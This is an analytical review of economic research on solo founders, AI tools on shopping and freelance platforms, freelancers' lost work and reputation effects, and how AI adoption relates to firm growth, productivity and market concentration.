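Solo founders led 30% of the companies founded in 2024 but received 14.7% of the cash that investors put into priced share sales that year, according to Walker and Shad. Much of that cash went to companies founded earlier, when fewer founders were solo, but 14.7% is low even compared with the 23.7% of companies founded in 2019 that had solo founders. Among companies that raised money in 2025, two-founder teams were the most common, at 36%. The median solo founder hired a first employee after 399 days, compared with 480 days for companies with several founders,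 so some solo founders may be hiring the skills that a co-founder would have brought.

Judged by revenue, the best solo founders look stronger and the typical one looks weaker. Among solo startups on Atlas, median revenue in the first six months fell 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose 19%. The top tenth earned 61 times the median in 2025, up from about 34 times four years earlier. The two yearly changes imply a ratio of about 39 in 2024, so most of the widening happened in one year.

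Many new weak startups would lower both the median and the revenue needed to reach the top tenth. Since revenue at that level rose, the best solo founders must have been earning more. The Peak's *solopreneur businesses are on the rise* also cites another Stripe figure, that the number of one-person businesses earning over $1 million a year more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Some of that increase may come from more businesses using Stripe.

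Carey reports that solo startups on Atlas earned more at first, but teams later pulled ahead. By the 24th month, the top tenth of startups with several founders earned 53% more than the top tenth of solo ones, even after accounting for investors' money. Among startups without outside funding, the gap at the 99th percentile was only 5%. Stripe sells Atlas to solo founders and has a reason to highlight the 5% figure, which depends on a small number of exceptional companies. That figure does show that a founder without a partner or an investor can come close to the top, but the 53% gap is a better guide for someone deciding whether to look for a co-founder.

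## AI on retail and freelance platforms

Many small businesses depend on somebody else's website to find customers. A small manufacturer may sell through an online marketplace, and the company that runs it can build in AI that does tasks the seller would otherwise have to learn. A self-employed translator may find clients on a freelance site, but customers there can use AI to do the work freelancers offer.

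### Seven tests on one shopping site

*Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments at an unnamed cross-border shopping platform, one of the world's largest. The platform connects hundreds of thousands of sellers, most of them small businesses, with shoppers in more than 100 countries. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the company added generative AI to seven parts of its service. In six of the experiments, it randomly assigned shoppers to the AI version or the usual one. In the seventh, which tested advertising titles, it randomly assigned products instead. Prices were the same in both groups.

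| Part of the service | Usual version | AI version | Effect of AI | Whose goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before buying | Automatic notice that nobody is available | Chatbot | Sales +16.3% | Platform's own |
| Search | Basic translation of the query | AI works out what the shopper wants | Sales +2.9% | Platform's and sellers' |
| Product descriptions | Human text, or none | AI text added above it | Sales +2.1% | Platform's own |
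| Phone notifications | About 2,000 messages written by staff | 2.7 million AI messages | Sales +1.6% (could be chance) | Platform's and sellers' |
| Titles of Google ads | Seller's title | Title rewritten by AI | Sales −4.5% (could be chance) | Platform's and sellers' |
| Disputed card payments | Outsourced workers | AI agent | Successful defences +15% | Platform's and sellers' |
| Live chat | Filipino agents working in English | Same agents with AI translation | Satisfaction +5.2% | Platform's and sellers' |

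The first five results come from purchase records. The last two come from the company's own analysts, who gave no margins of error. One of the five researchers works for the company, and two others had consulted for it.

The chatbot had the largest effect because shoppers who asked a question before buying had previously been told that no help was available. When the company compared the chatbot with human agents, sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. Sales rose most, by 25% over no service, when the chatbot passed difficult questions to people. A one-person shop with only the chatbot might therefore get about two thirds of that gain, while a shop with staff on call might get all of it.

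Product descriptions followed the same pattern. Products with English descriptions of fewer than 50 words sold 6.5% more after AI added text, while those with longer English descriptions saw no clear change in sales. AI helped most where sellers had written the least, as the levelling argument predicts.

But the chatbot and the new descriptions covered only goods that the platform sells itself, so two of the three clear gains in sales went to the platform, which competes with the small sellers. Fang and colleagues point out that small sellers can't staff a chat service in many languages either, so the chatbot might help them just as much, but nobody tested that.

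### Did small sellers gain more?

The search test is the best evidence on this question because it covered independent sellers and had a clear overall effect. The researchers classified the sellers in three ways and compared how much more shoppers with AI search spent at each kind of shop.

| How sellers were divided | Smaller or newer sellers | Larger or older sellers | p-value of the difference |
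|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | +3.7% | +2.2% | 0.57 |
| Under five years on the platform, or longer | +5.4% | +0.6% | 0.07 |
| Fewer than three staff accounts, or more | +5.2% | +0.2% | 0.05 |

Shops with few staff accounts had about 55% of sales without AI search. They received about 96% of the increase in sales with AI search, but the increase was so small that their share of all sales rose only to about 56%.

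This result may also be partly luck. Fang and colleagues made the same three comparisons for notifications and advertising titles, making nine in all with the search test. Seven favored smaller or newer sellers, but only the two in the search test had p-values below 0.1, and chance alone would produce about one. In the notification test, sellers with more than five years on the platform seemed to do better than newer ones. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, calls AI a "market equalizer" in its summary, but the current paper reports limited statistical evidence of any difference between sellers.

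The definition of a small seller is also loose. For annual sales, the "small" group includes every seller in the bottom half of total sales, which could include some substantial companies, and the "large" group includes the platform's own shops. The search test covered shoppers who wrote in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, which the old search handled badly, so a better search engine might do less for sellers whose customers write in Spanish or English.

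Still, newer sellers could plausibly gain from AI search. Keyword search favours sellers who have learned which words shoppers type, but AI search can find a suitable product based on what a shopper means, even if its seller hasn't learned those words.

### AI that somebody else has set up

The sellers on the shopping platform benefited from AI search without doing anything, because engineers chose the tasks, wrote the instructions and checked the results. Owners in the Kenyan experiment and the INSEAD founders had to use their own judgment. The owners had to pick the good suggestions out of a list, and the founders had to find where AI would help in their work.

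Even with 1.8 million shoppers, the 2.9% rise in sales in the search test was barely statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. A shop with a few hundred visitors a month that rewrote its product pages with a chatbot could not tell from its sales whether the change had worked.

The advertising titles show a mistake that an owner would probably miss. One seller's title for a pair of sunglasses began with "2024 New Arrival". The AI version dropped those words and read more like ordinary English. But Google Shopping shows the first few words of a title most prominently, and products with AI titles got fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of advertising training. An owner who asked a chatbot for a better title in 2024 could easily have got the same result.

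This convenience makes sellers dependent on the platform, which decides who gets a tool and tried out its chatbot on its own goods first. The platform can also give the same tool to every competing seller. No seller then gains an edge over another, but sellers can still gain as a group if more people buy. That seems to have happened here, since AI raised the share of shoppers who bought something and left the size of their orders about the same. Fang and colleagues estimate that the gains add up to about $5 in extra sales per shopper per year, assuming that the effects last and don't overlap. They warn that rival platforms may add similar tools, which could shrink the gains.

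The dispute service also replaced outsourced work. When a shopper asks a bank to reverse a card payment, the seller can contest it with evidence, but sellers had been leaving more than half of these disputes unanswered. Three to five outsourced workers then began handling most cases with standard templates. The AI agent took over their job and won more often, so small sellers recovered money they would have lost.

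### How ratings build on themselves

On freelance platforms, the seller is usually one person. A restaurant owner can post a menu translation job, read the proposals and hire a translator for a fixed price or by the hour. The translator is a nonemployer firm, and the client often is too.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) describes freelancer profiles on Upwork, one of the largest of these platforms. Each profile shows clients a title, a description, skills, education, past jobs, an hourly rate and ratings from earlier clients. When a job ends, the client can leave a score and a comment, which become part of the freelancer's public record. Upwork also gives badges such as "Top Rated" to freelancers with strong records.

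Ratings help clients, who can't meet the people they hire, but also produce the cumulative advantage that Merton described among scientists. A freelancer with good ratings wins more jobs, which bring more ratings. Suppose a client with a $200 job expects a 5% chance of useless work from a freelancer with good ratings and a 20% chance from one with none. The expected loss is $10 with the first and $40 with the second, so the newcomer has to charge $30 less to be equally attractive, even if both would do the job equally well.

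Clients also seem to rely more on ratings as they gain experience. Siddiq and Zhang cite Kokkodis and Ransbotham (2023), who found that new clients first try cheaper freelancers with weaker reputations and turn to better-rated ones after a bad experience. The result is a very uneven market. The freelancers Siddiq and Zhang studied, all of whom had won work in 2022, averaged about two contracts per quarter, but more than half of their individual quarterly totals were zero.

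AI could weaken the loop. If a chatbot lets almost any competent person write an acceptable product description, the client in the example might expect a 3% chance of failure from the established freelancer and 6% from the newcomer. The newcomer would then need to offer a discount of $6 instead of $30.

AI could also strengthen the loop by making newcomers' proposals look alike. A newcomer without ratings could once stand out with a thoughtful application. Cui and colleagues (2025) found that freelancers on a platform with an AI cover letter tool tailored their letters more, but a tailored letter became a weaker predictor of whether the client replied. Clients might therefore rely more on ratings, which are harder to produce with a chatbot.

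### The first months after ChatGPT

The earliest studies measured how much work freelancers lost. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare people who wrote, edited or proofread with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. The two groups' jobs and earnings had followed similar trends until ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%, relative to the others. Designers and illustrators had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022.

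The 2% estimate that people still quote for the fall in freelance writers' jobs is probably much too low. Hui and colleagues measured jobs on a scale similar to a logarithm that can handle zeros. Because the average freelancer started no job in most months, a fall of 0.02 on that scale is not a 2% fall in jobs. They also found that writers' chance of getting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they put at about 10% of its earlier level, and that those who still found work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these two results imply that writers' jobs fell by roughly 14%.

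*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) tracks the jobs that clients posted on a leading freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for work that depends more on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators were released. Freelancers then had to compete for fewer jobs.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while freelancers in technical fields benefited. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported a similar split in Upwork's data, with AI replacing simple, repetitive work and creating demand for AI-related jobs.

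### Did the best-rated freelancers lose more?

A strong record did not protect freelancers, although Hui and colleagues had expected that it might. Among writers with a "Top Rated" badge, jobs fell by an estimated 4.1% and earnings by 14.1%, compared with 1.7% and 5.4% among writers without one.

These figures have the same problem as the 2%, so they are only weak evidence that the best freelancers lost the most and that the gap between freelancers narrowed as a result. When most of the data are zeros, a group that normally works more will show a larger fall even if it loses the same proportion of its work. If badge holders usually got about two and a half times as much work as the others, an equal proportional loss would produce the whole difference. That is plausible, since Upwork awards badges to freelancers for their records.

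In their paper, the three researchers called the evidence suggestive, but in a summary for Brookings, a Washington think tank, they described the losses as especially pronounced among experienced freelancers. One of their measures doesn't support that, since the number of jobs a writer had done before ChatGPT made no clear difference to the losses.

Siddiq and Zhang have much better data on how the value of a reputation changed, because theirs run to March 2026 and cover 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts. They built a model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer wins in a quarter from their profile, ratings and hourly rate, and measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. Then they compared occupations before and after ChatGPT, according to the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model can do.

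In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation, freelancers' profiles and ratings became 7.8% less important relative to unexposed occupations, and price became 1.1% more important. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, a summary from the researchers' own university, adds that the hiring advantage of people with strong profiles shrank by 6.2% on average and by 10.3% by early 2026. By then, cheaper freelancers in the most exposed occupations were winning 7.9% more contracts, although total demand in exposed fields had fallen by 7%.

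A good reputation is therefore less of an advantage than it was, but about 90% of the advantage remained even in occupations where AI can do most of the work. The average freelancer in the sample worked in an occupation with an AI exposure score of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the typical decline was smaller.

The effect could be larger than these estimates because AI also affected the comparison group. The exposure scores cover only what language models can do, so logo and brand design score zero, but both earlier studies found that designers lost work to image generators. If clients also began to choose designers by price, the comparison understates how much value reputation has lost.

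### Getting the first job

Siddiq and Zhang found that work moved towards cheaper freelancers, who are not necessarily new ones. Their sample included only people who had won a contract in 2022, so nobody in it joined after ChatGPT. They also had no record of who used AI. UCLA Anderson Review describes less experienced freelancers using AI to improve their work, which may well be happening, but these data can't confirm it.

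Newcomers may have lost opportunities that these figures don't capture. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, which is good for people who can win them. But a newcomer with no ratings usually starts with small, simple jobs, such as a short translation or a page of proofreading, which a client can now do with a chatbot.

Teutloff and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on beginners. According to the summary of their results in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), demand fell for writing and translation, especially for short jobs. In fields where AI makes skilled people more useful, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. So established writers lost part of their advantage over cheaper rivals, while established programmers increased their advantage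 over beginners. No study has directly compared the losses of top-rated freelancers with those of people who tried to join a platform after 2022 and never won a first job. Those people barely appear in data on completed work.

More recent figures from Upwork show a similar split within AI work. Its Future Workforce Index for 2026 reports that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, but the average contract paid 13% less, so total pay in the category grew by about 65%. Freelancers who did more complex work with AI earned 45% more than before. Upwork has an interest in presenting AI as good for freelancers. The 34% also doesn't show what a beginner would gain by adding AI to a profile, because people who already had skills and clients were probably the first to offer AI services.

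### From freelance sites to AI companies

Demand on a freelance site could fall for many reasons, including higher interest rates. Payment records come closer to showing whether the same companies that stopped hiring freelancers began paying for AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, the corporate card company where Stevens works, to follow firms that paid a freelance marketplace, such as Upwork or Fiverr, in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

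| Share of the firms' total spending | End of 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance marketplaces | 0.66% | 0.14% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% |

More than half of the firms that used a marketplace in spring 2022 spent nothing there three years later. But Stevens chose the firms because they were hiring freelancers in early 2022. Some had a single project, such as a new website, and would have stopped even without AI.

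To separate the effects of AI from such ordinary changes, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them a little. The heavy users cut marketplace spending much more and increased AI spending more. For each dollar they cut, they spent about 3 cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic. The figure was 30 cents for a group that had relied on freelancers somewhat less. His other results imply about 5 cents for the heaviest users, so the 3-cent estimate is rough.

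The comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because the firms with unusually high freelance bills in 2022 had the most room to fall back to normal. Stevens also found that the heaviest users' spending already differed from the others' in late 2021, before ChatGPT. If some of the cut would have happened without AI, the 3 cents did not replace a full dollar's worth of freelance work. The figure also leaves out the wages of employees who now write the instructions and check the results.

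Even if all the money the firms stopped spending on the marketplaces had gone to the two AI companies, it would account for less than a fifth of what the firms spent with those companies in 2025.

Stevens did not divide the firms by size. His heaviest users had put at least 75% of their spending through freelance marketplaces, and such firms are probably small, since large ones also have rent, software and suppliers to pay for. This weakly suggests that small buyers switched most readily. Upwork's results point to growth among somewhat bigger customers. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that spending on Upwork's Business Plus plan rose by 174% in a year, as the larger of its small and medium-sized customers brought in more complex and regular work. Some of that increase may have come from customers changing plans. Upwork's Hayden Brown said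 very small firms were moving towards AI-related work.

### When a small firm stops hiring a smaller one

Suppose a shop used to pay a freelance copywriter $1,000 a year and now does the writing with AI. At Stevens' rates, it spends between $30 and $300 on AI and saves between $700 and $970. If the owner spends 20 hours writing and checking the text and values that time at $25 an hour, the saving falls by $500, to between $200 and $470. The freelancer loses the whole $1,000 and has to find other work to fill those hours.

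The savings to client firms are also spread much more thinly than the losses to freelancers. Freelance marketplaces accounted for 0.66% of spending at the firms Stevens followed. For a firm that spends $500,000 a year, that is $3,300, and a fall to 0.14% saves it $2,600, about half a percent of its costs. A freelancer with five such clients would lose $13,000, which could be most of a year's income.

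Some buyers gain from AI without taking work from anybody, such as an owner who could never afford a copywriter and now uses a $20 subscription. Better tools can also help small sellers reach new customers. Hui and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), who found that machine translation on eBay increased small businesses' international trade, even if it lowered translators' earnings. The search test on the shopping platform also helped people who typed in Polish or Arabic find more of what they wanted.

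Freelancers use AI too, and can do more work in the same time. Whether that makes them better off depends on whether they or their clients keep the savings. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used generative AI. Most of the users expected it to shrink their market, and most of them thought it would replace other people. The interviewer doubts this can last, because clients who have the same tools expect to pay for fewer hours.

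A writer who charges $50 for an article that takes five hours earns $10 an hour. If AI cuts the work to two hours and the price stays at $50, hourly pay rises to $25. If clients will pay only for two hours at the old rate, the price falls to $20, and the writer needs two and a half times as many articles to earn the same income while the number of jobs is shrinking. Brown told analysts that clients increasingly assume freelancers will use AI without mentioning it in the job description, which suggests that many already expect the lower price.

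Much of this loss occurs outside the countries where the gain is measured. Only 16% of the freelancers in Hui and colleagues' main sample were based in the United States. When an American shop replaces a translator in Dhaka with a chatbot, American surveys may record the shop's lower costs, but they do not cover the translator's business.

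## Growth after AI adoption in established firms

A shop that replaces its copywriter with a chatbot saves a few hundred dollars a year. A company with a research department and years of customer data might gain much more from AI. Economists were studying such companies well before ChatGPT, and their early results are the best evidence that AI mostly benefits firms that are already ahead, though newer results are less clear-cut.

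### Hiring AI specialists, 2010 to 2018

In the 2010s, a company that wanted to use AI usually had to employ people who could build it. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, therefore measured each company's AI investment by the share of its staff who did AI work. To identify those workers, they scored every skill in 180 million job advertisements by how often it appeared alongside machine learning, computer vision or language processing. They then searched the job histories of 535 million people for the highest-scoring skills, such as "deep learning".

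The main comparison covers 1,052 listed American companies outside the technology industry. If one company's share of AI workers rose by a standard deviation more than another's between 2010 and 2018, its sales grew by an extra 19.5%, its staff by 18.1% and its market value by 22.3%. It also registered about 13% more trademarks and 24% more product patents. Sales per worker didn't change, and costs rose about as fast as sales. AI seems to have helped these companies sell more without making them more efficient.

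The gains depended heavily on how big a company already was.

| Company's size in 2010, within its industry | Extra sales | Extra staff | Extra market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2.1% | +0.8% |
| Middle third | +18.3% | +15.7% | +17.0% |
| Largest third | +20.4% | +18.2% | +24.2% |

The figures in the first row are all close enough to zero that they could be due to chance. Babina and colleagues think large firms gained more because they collect more data. But the middle third of firms did almost as well as the largest third on sales and staff, which we would not expect if data were the only reason. Part of the gap may also come from how AI adoption is measured. In a company with 100 employees, hiring one AI specialist raises the AI share of its workforce by about one percentage point, so the measure is noisier for small firms, which pushes their estimates towards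 zero.

Even the smallest third of firms in the study are publicly traded, so the results can't show what AI did for a family firm. The study also covers a period when AI required scarce and expensive specialists, a barrier that chatbots have since lowered.

### Heavy and light spenders since ChatGPT

For the years since ChatGPT, payment records can replace job records as a way to identify firms that adopted AI. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched the spending of 21,559 American firms that are customers of Ramp with monthly staff numbers. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimates those numbers from online profiles. A firm became an adopter in the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. The researchers ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months and treated the top third as heavy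 users.

| | Never adopted | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median staff growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 26% | 50% | 64% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
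| Change in staff after adoption | – | −0.6% (could be chance) | +10.2% |

The 10.2% increase in headcount is an average over the first two years after adoption, equal to about three extra jobs at a firm of 27 people. The number of entry-level staff rose by 12%, so on balance heavy users weren't replacing junior employees with chatbots.

Adopters as a whole were larger than non-adopters, but the heavy users, who accounted for all the growth, were much smaller. Their advantage was in skill and money. They paid high salaries and had been growing fast before they adopted AI. Among all adopters, 34% had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of non-adopters. A heavy user with the group's average staff and spending would pay about $900 a month for AI, roughly 30 times what the median small business that paid for AI spent in 2025, according to JPMorganChase's records.

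Part of the size difference arises because small firms divide the $100 minimum among fewer employees. A five-person firm at the minimum spends $20 per employee, about seven times the light users' average. A 200-person company would have to spend $4,000 a month to match that rate.

Because adopters were already growing faster than firms that never adopted, Kharazian and colleagues compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did so at a similar intensity, adjusting for industry. Before adoption, the two groups had grown at about the same pace. This method removes any difference between firms that buy AI and firms that don't, but it doesn't account for why a firm adopts when it does. For example, a startup that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire ten people in the same year because it can now afford both. Heavy users' staff numbers also differed measurably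 from those of the comparison firms in 3 of the 11 months the researchers checked before adoption.

The only statistically clear gain was in the information sector, which includes software and media, where heavy users had about 13% more staff. The researchers still advise young jobseekers to prefer employers that use AI. All three work for Ramp or Revelio Labs, and Ramp sells its cards and software to companies that spend a lot, so it has some interest in favorable findings about spending. The study covers only firms with at least five staff and $5,000 a month of spending through Ramp, which excludes nearly all one-person businesses. It measures staff numbers but not profit.

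### A productivity loss first

The evidence from factories is less encouraging. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about AI in 2017 and 2021, before generative tools were common. The survey covered AI for tasks such as inspecting products by camera, predicting machine failures and guiding robots. About 23% of plants used some form of this AI in 2021.

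For each standard deviation of extra AI use, plants produced about 1.3% less than similar plants with the same staff and equipment. That comparison could understate the loss if well-run plants adopt AI first. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a factor that affects whether a firm adopts AI but should not affect its results in any other way. They chose whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as the barrier to using AI. With this method, the estimated loss was about 44%.

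The 44% applies only to the roughly 3% of plants in the sample that used AI because the manager saw no shortage of skills and would otherwise not have used it. The estimate is also fragile. Plants without a reported skills gap used only 0.083 standard deviations more AI than the rest, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. The method attributes that entire shortfall to the small difference in AI use and so multiplies it by about twelve. This gives a 54% fall in output per worker, while the 44% figure also takes equipment into account. If some of the shortfall has another cause, the method multiplies that part by twelve too.

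The productivity difference may have another cause. The shares of managers naming each barrier add up to about 100%, so each manager seems to have named just one. The most common answers were cost (43%) and having no use for AI (28%), while 12% named expertise. Managers in that last group may already have found a use for AI and the money to pay for it, and their plants may be better run anyway. McElheran and colleagues partly address this by looking at custom workshops and single-plant firms, where the answer to the skills question made no difference to AI use. They found no clear productivity difference there either. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

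The productivity loss was smaller in a second dataset, which follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and lets researchers compare each firm with its own past. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2% lower productivity. Among firms that survived until 2021, those using AI in 2017 then grew slightly faster than the others, with 0.8% more staff and 0.5% more revenue.

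This dip and recovery, known as the J-curve, seems to come from the work of changing a production line. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Most of the loss came from plants more than 25 years old, many of which dropped older management routines, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures, before AI could make up for them.

The paper's estimates by age imply the following for a firm that uses one standard deviation more AI than a similar one.

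| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012–17 | Extra revenue growth, 2017–21 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.9% |
| 13 years | no change | +1.0% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.4% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | −0.2% |

On these figures, a five-year-old manufacturer has no dip after adopting AI, while a fifty-year-old one has a dip and does not recover by 2021. That is evidence against a simple rich-get-richer pattern, because established routines were a handicap. For the average firm, the later rise in the J-curve is still mostly a prediction. Sales fell by about 2.6% in the first period, and the extra growth in the second had made up less than a fifth of that loss after four years. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different controls, but it doesn't suggest a quick payoff.

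### Who can afford the dip

Suppose a workshop installs an AI system that disrupts production at first and pays off later.

| Year | Change in profit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| 2 | −$20,000 | −$50,000 |
| 3 | $0 | −$50,000 |
| 4 | +$20,000 | −$30,000 |
| 5 | +$40,000 | +$10,000 |

An owner with $60,000 in savings ends up $10,000 better off and continues to gain, while an owner with $40,000 makes an equally good investment but runs out of money in the second year. A researcher who surveys the surviving workshops in year five will find only successes, which is one reason to be careful with the growth figures for manufacturers that survived until 2021.

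Large firms have further ways to get through the dip. McElheran and colleagues estimate that factories that didn't use AI but belonged to companies that used it elsewhere had about 40% higher output per worker. This estimate relies on the same fragile instrument, but the mechanism is plausible because a company can apply lessons from mistakes at one factory to its others, which a firm with only one factory can't do.

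Banks show a similar pattern. *The Innovation Tax* finds that adopting generative AI cut American banks' return on equity by about 4.3 percentage points, and that smaller banks bore proportionally larger costs. This weakens the argument that big banks' complicated computer systems give small banks an advantage.

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to search the transcripts of 340,361 earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies discuss results with investors. They looked for evidence that a company was actually using AI, then paired 1,296 adopters with similar companies that never adopted it.

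| Yearly change after adoption, by total assets | Staff growth | Revenue growth | Debt as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.7 points (could be chance) | −0.2 points (could be chance) | +0.1 points (could be chance) |
| Middle third | −1.9 points | −1.8 points | +2.9 points |
| Largest third | −0.5 points (could be chance) | −1.2 points | −0.6 points (could be chance) |

The debt column shows a change in level, not a yearly rate. The largest companies got through a period of slower sales without clearly cutting staff or borrowing more, while medium-sized companies cut staff and borrowed more. The "small" group includes only publicly traded companies, and only 281 of them adopted AI, so the first row doesn't rule out a dip among small firms.

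Cash may matter much less for adopting a chatbot than for adopting AI in a factory. A café owner who finds a $20 subscription useless loses only the fee and a few evenings. The J-curve is a serious obstacle for a small firm that wants to rebuild its operations around AI, but hardly an obstacle for one that wants help with emails.

### Productivity by firm size in 2026

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how the effects of AI vary with firm size. It used a yearly investment survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States, from 2019 to 2024. It found that AI raised output per worker by 4% with no loss of jobs, and that the gains went mainly to medium and large firms. Firms that also invested in software and data or in training gained more, so smaller firms may have missed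 out because they adopted AI without those investments.

The survey grouped "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" together, and its data start three years before ChatGPT. The results are therefore weak evidence about a small firm that began using a chatbot in 2024.

Rice and Guerrini reported results separately for the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, adopters' revenue grew about 1.75 percentage points a year more slowly than that of similar companies. Afterwards the difference disappeared, and revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points faster, although that could still be chance. Staff growth slowed by 0.7 points. This looks like either the start of the J-curve's rise or the effect of tools that replace labour more easily. The researchers didn't break the later results down by company size, so it is unclear whether smaller companies shared in the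 improvement.

Large companies don't necessarily gain much from AI either. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds that only 11% of the largest listed American companies had built AI deeply into their business by 2025, and two thirds of those were technology firms. The deep adopters were no more productive than the others. The paper relies on legally binding company reports, which should contain less hype but may omit uses that lawyers thought too minor to mention.

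### Cause and selection

Several of these papers compare adopters with other firms both before and after adjusting for differences between the two groups, so readers can see how much of the adopters' lead remains.

| Study and outcome | Simple comparison | After allowing for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues: staff, light users | +6.5% | −0.6% (could be chance) |
| Kharazian and colleagues: staff, heavy users | +12.6% | +10.2% |
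| Aldasoro and colleagues: output per worker | about +22% | +4% |
| McElheran and colleagues: output of plants | about +10% | −1.3% |
| Babina and colleagues: sales over eight years | about +20% | +32% |

Light users of AI added staff faster than non-adopters, but no faster than firms about to adopt, so selection explains their whole lead. In Europe, selection explains about four fifths of adopters' lead in output per worker. The published averages are rounded, so the true lead could be anywhere from 10% to 35%, but even at 10%, selection would explain more than half of it. The European estimate separates cause from selection by using the adoption rate of similar American firms as an instrument. That works only if whatever led those American firms to adopt did not also make their European counterparts more productive. This is hard to establish, so the 4% estimate may be too high.

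In the factory data, plant size explains most of the unadjusted lead that AI users have over non-users. Bigger plants produce more and use more AI, and the lead falls below 1% once McElheran and colleagues adjust for size and industry.

In the last row of the table, by contrast, the estimated gain rises from about 20% to 32%. For this estimate, Babina and colleagues used an instrument: whether a company had recruited science and engineering graduates before 2010 from universities that were strong in AI research, which made it easier to hire AI specialists later. With fewer controls, the estimate was as high as 51%, and this much variation makes it a weak guide to the size of the gain. The companies had not grown unusually fast before 2010, and their sales pulled ahead only two to three years after they hired AI specialists, so growth probably didn't cause the AI investment. Companies with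 ties to those universities may still have had other advantages in a decade when technical talent was valuable.

Most of the gap between a typical adopter and a typical non-adopter seems to have existed before adoption. AI itself probably adds a few percent to productivity at firms that also invest in data and training, and close to nothing at firms that only buy a few subscriptions. The effect on heavy users is harder to judge. A better comparison shrinks their lead by only about a fifth, but the timing of their adoption is also the hardest to explain without a new round of investment or a product that had just become successful.

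### Does AI concentrate markets?

Babina and colleagues found that the largest firms gained market share from 2010 to 2018 in industries where AI hiring grew more, as expected if large firms benefit more from AI. Where AI hiring rose by one standard deviation more, the top company's share of sales among listed firms rose by an extra 1.4 percentage points, though the evidence for that figure is fairly weak. The four largest firms also gained share in Census data that include private companies. Sales in these industries grew by 17% more than in others, so smaller firms could lose share without selling less.

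Firooz and colleagues repeated the test with AI job advertisements and extended it to 2025.

| Link with one standard deviation more AI hiring | 2010–18 | 2019–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Top company's share of industry sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points (could be chance) |
| Prices relative to costs | +5.2% (weak evidence) | +4.2% |

The link between AI and the leaders' market share disappeared. This fits their model, in which concentration rises while only big firms use AI and falls once smaller ones adopt it. But job ads may no longer be a good measure of AI use. A company that wanted AI in 2014 had to advertise for a specialist, while one that wants it in 2025 can buy 500 subscriptions without advertising any AI jobs, so industries full of such companies would appear to use little AI. The first figure is also nearly six times the 1.4 points in the earlier study, which suggests that results based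 on fewer than 90 industries depend a lot on how researchers choose and weight the industries.

Companies in industries with more AI hiring continued to raise their prices relative to their costs after 2019. Firms can therefore become more profitable even where the leading firm's market share doesn't grow, and their customers, including small businesses, may pay higher prices.

An OECD paper, *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), separates firms that use AI from firms that develop it. Using older, non-generative AI had no significant link with market power. Patenting AI was associated with faster growth in prices relative to costs, especially in information and communications technology, where AI is the product. The paper's evidence on generative AI is only descriptive, and suggests both openings for smaller firms and advantages for firms that already have stronger capabilities.

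The companies that sell AI may therefore threaten competition more than the larger rivals that use it. The OECD paper describes an active market for AI startups, with plenty of venture capital, in which large incumbents often buy the new companies. A founder who sells to an incumbent may do very well, but the market then has one fewer independent competitor.
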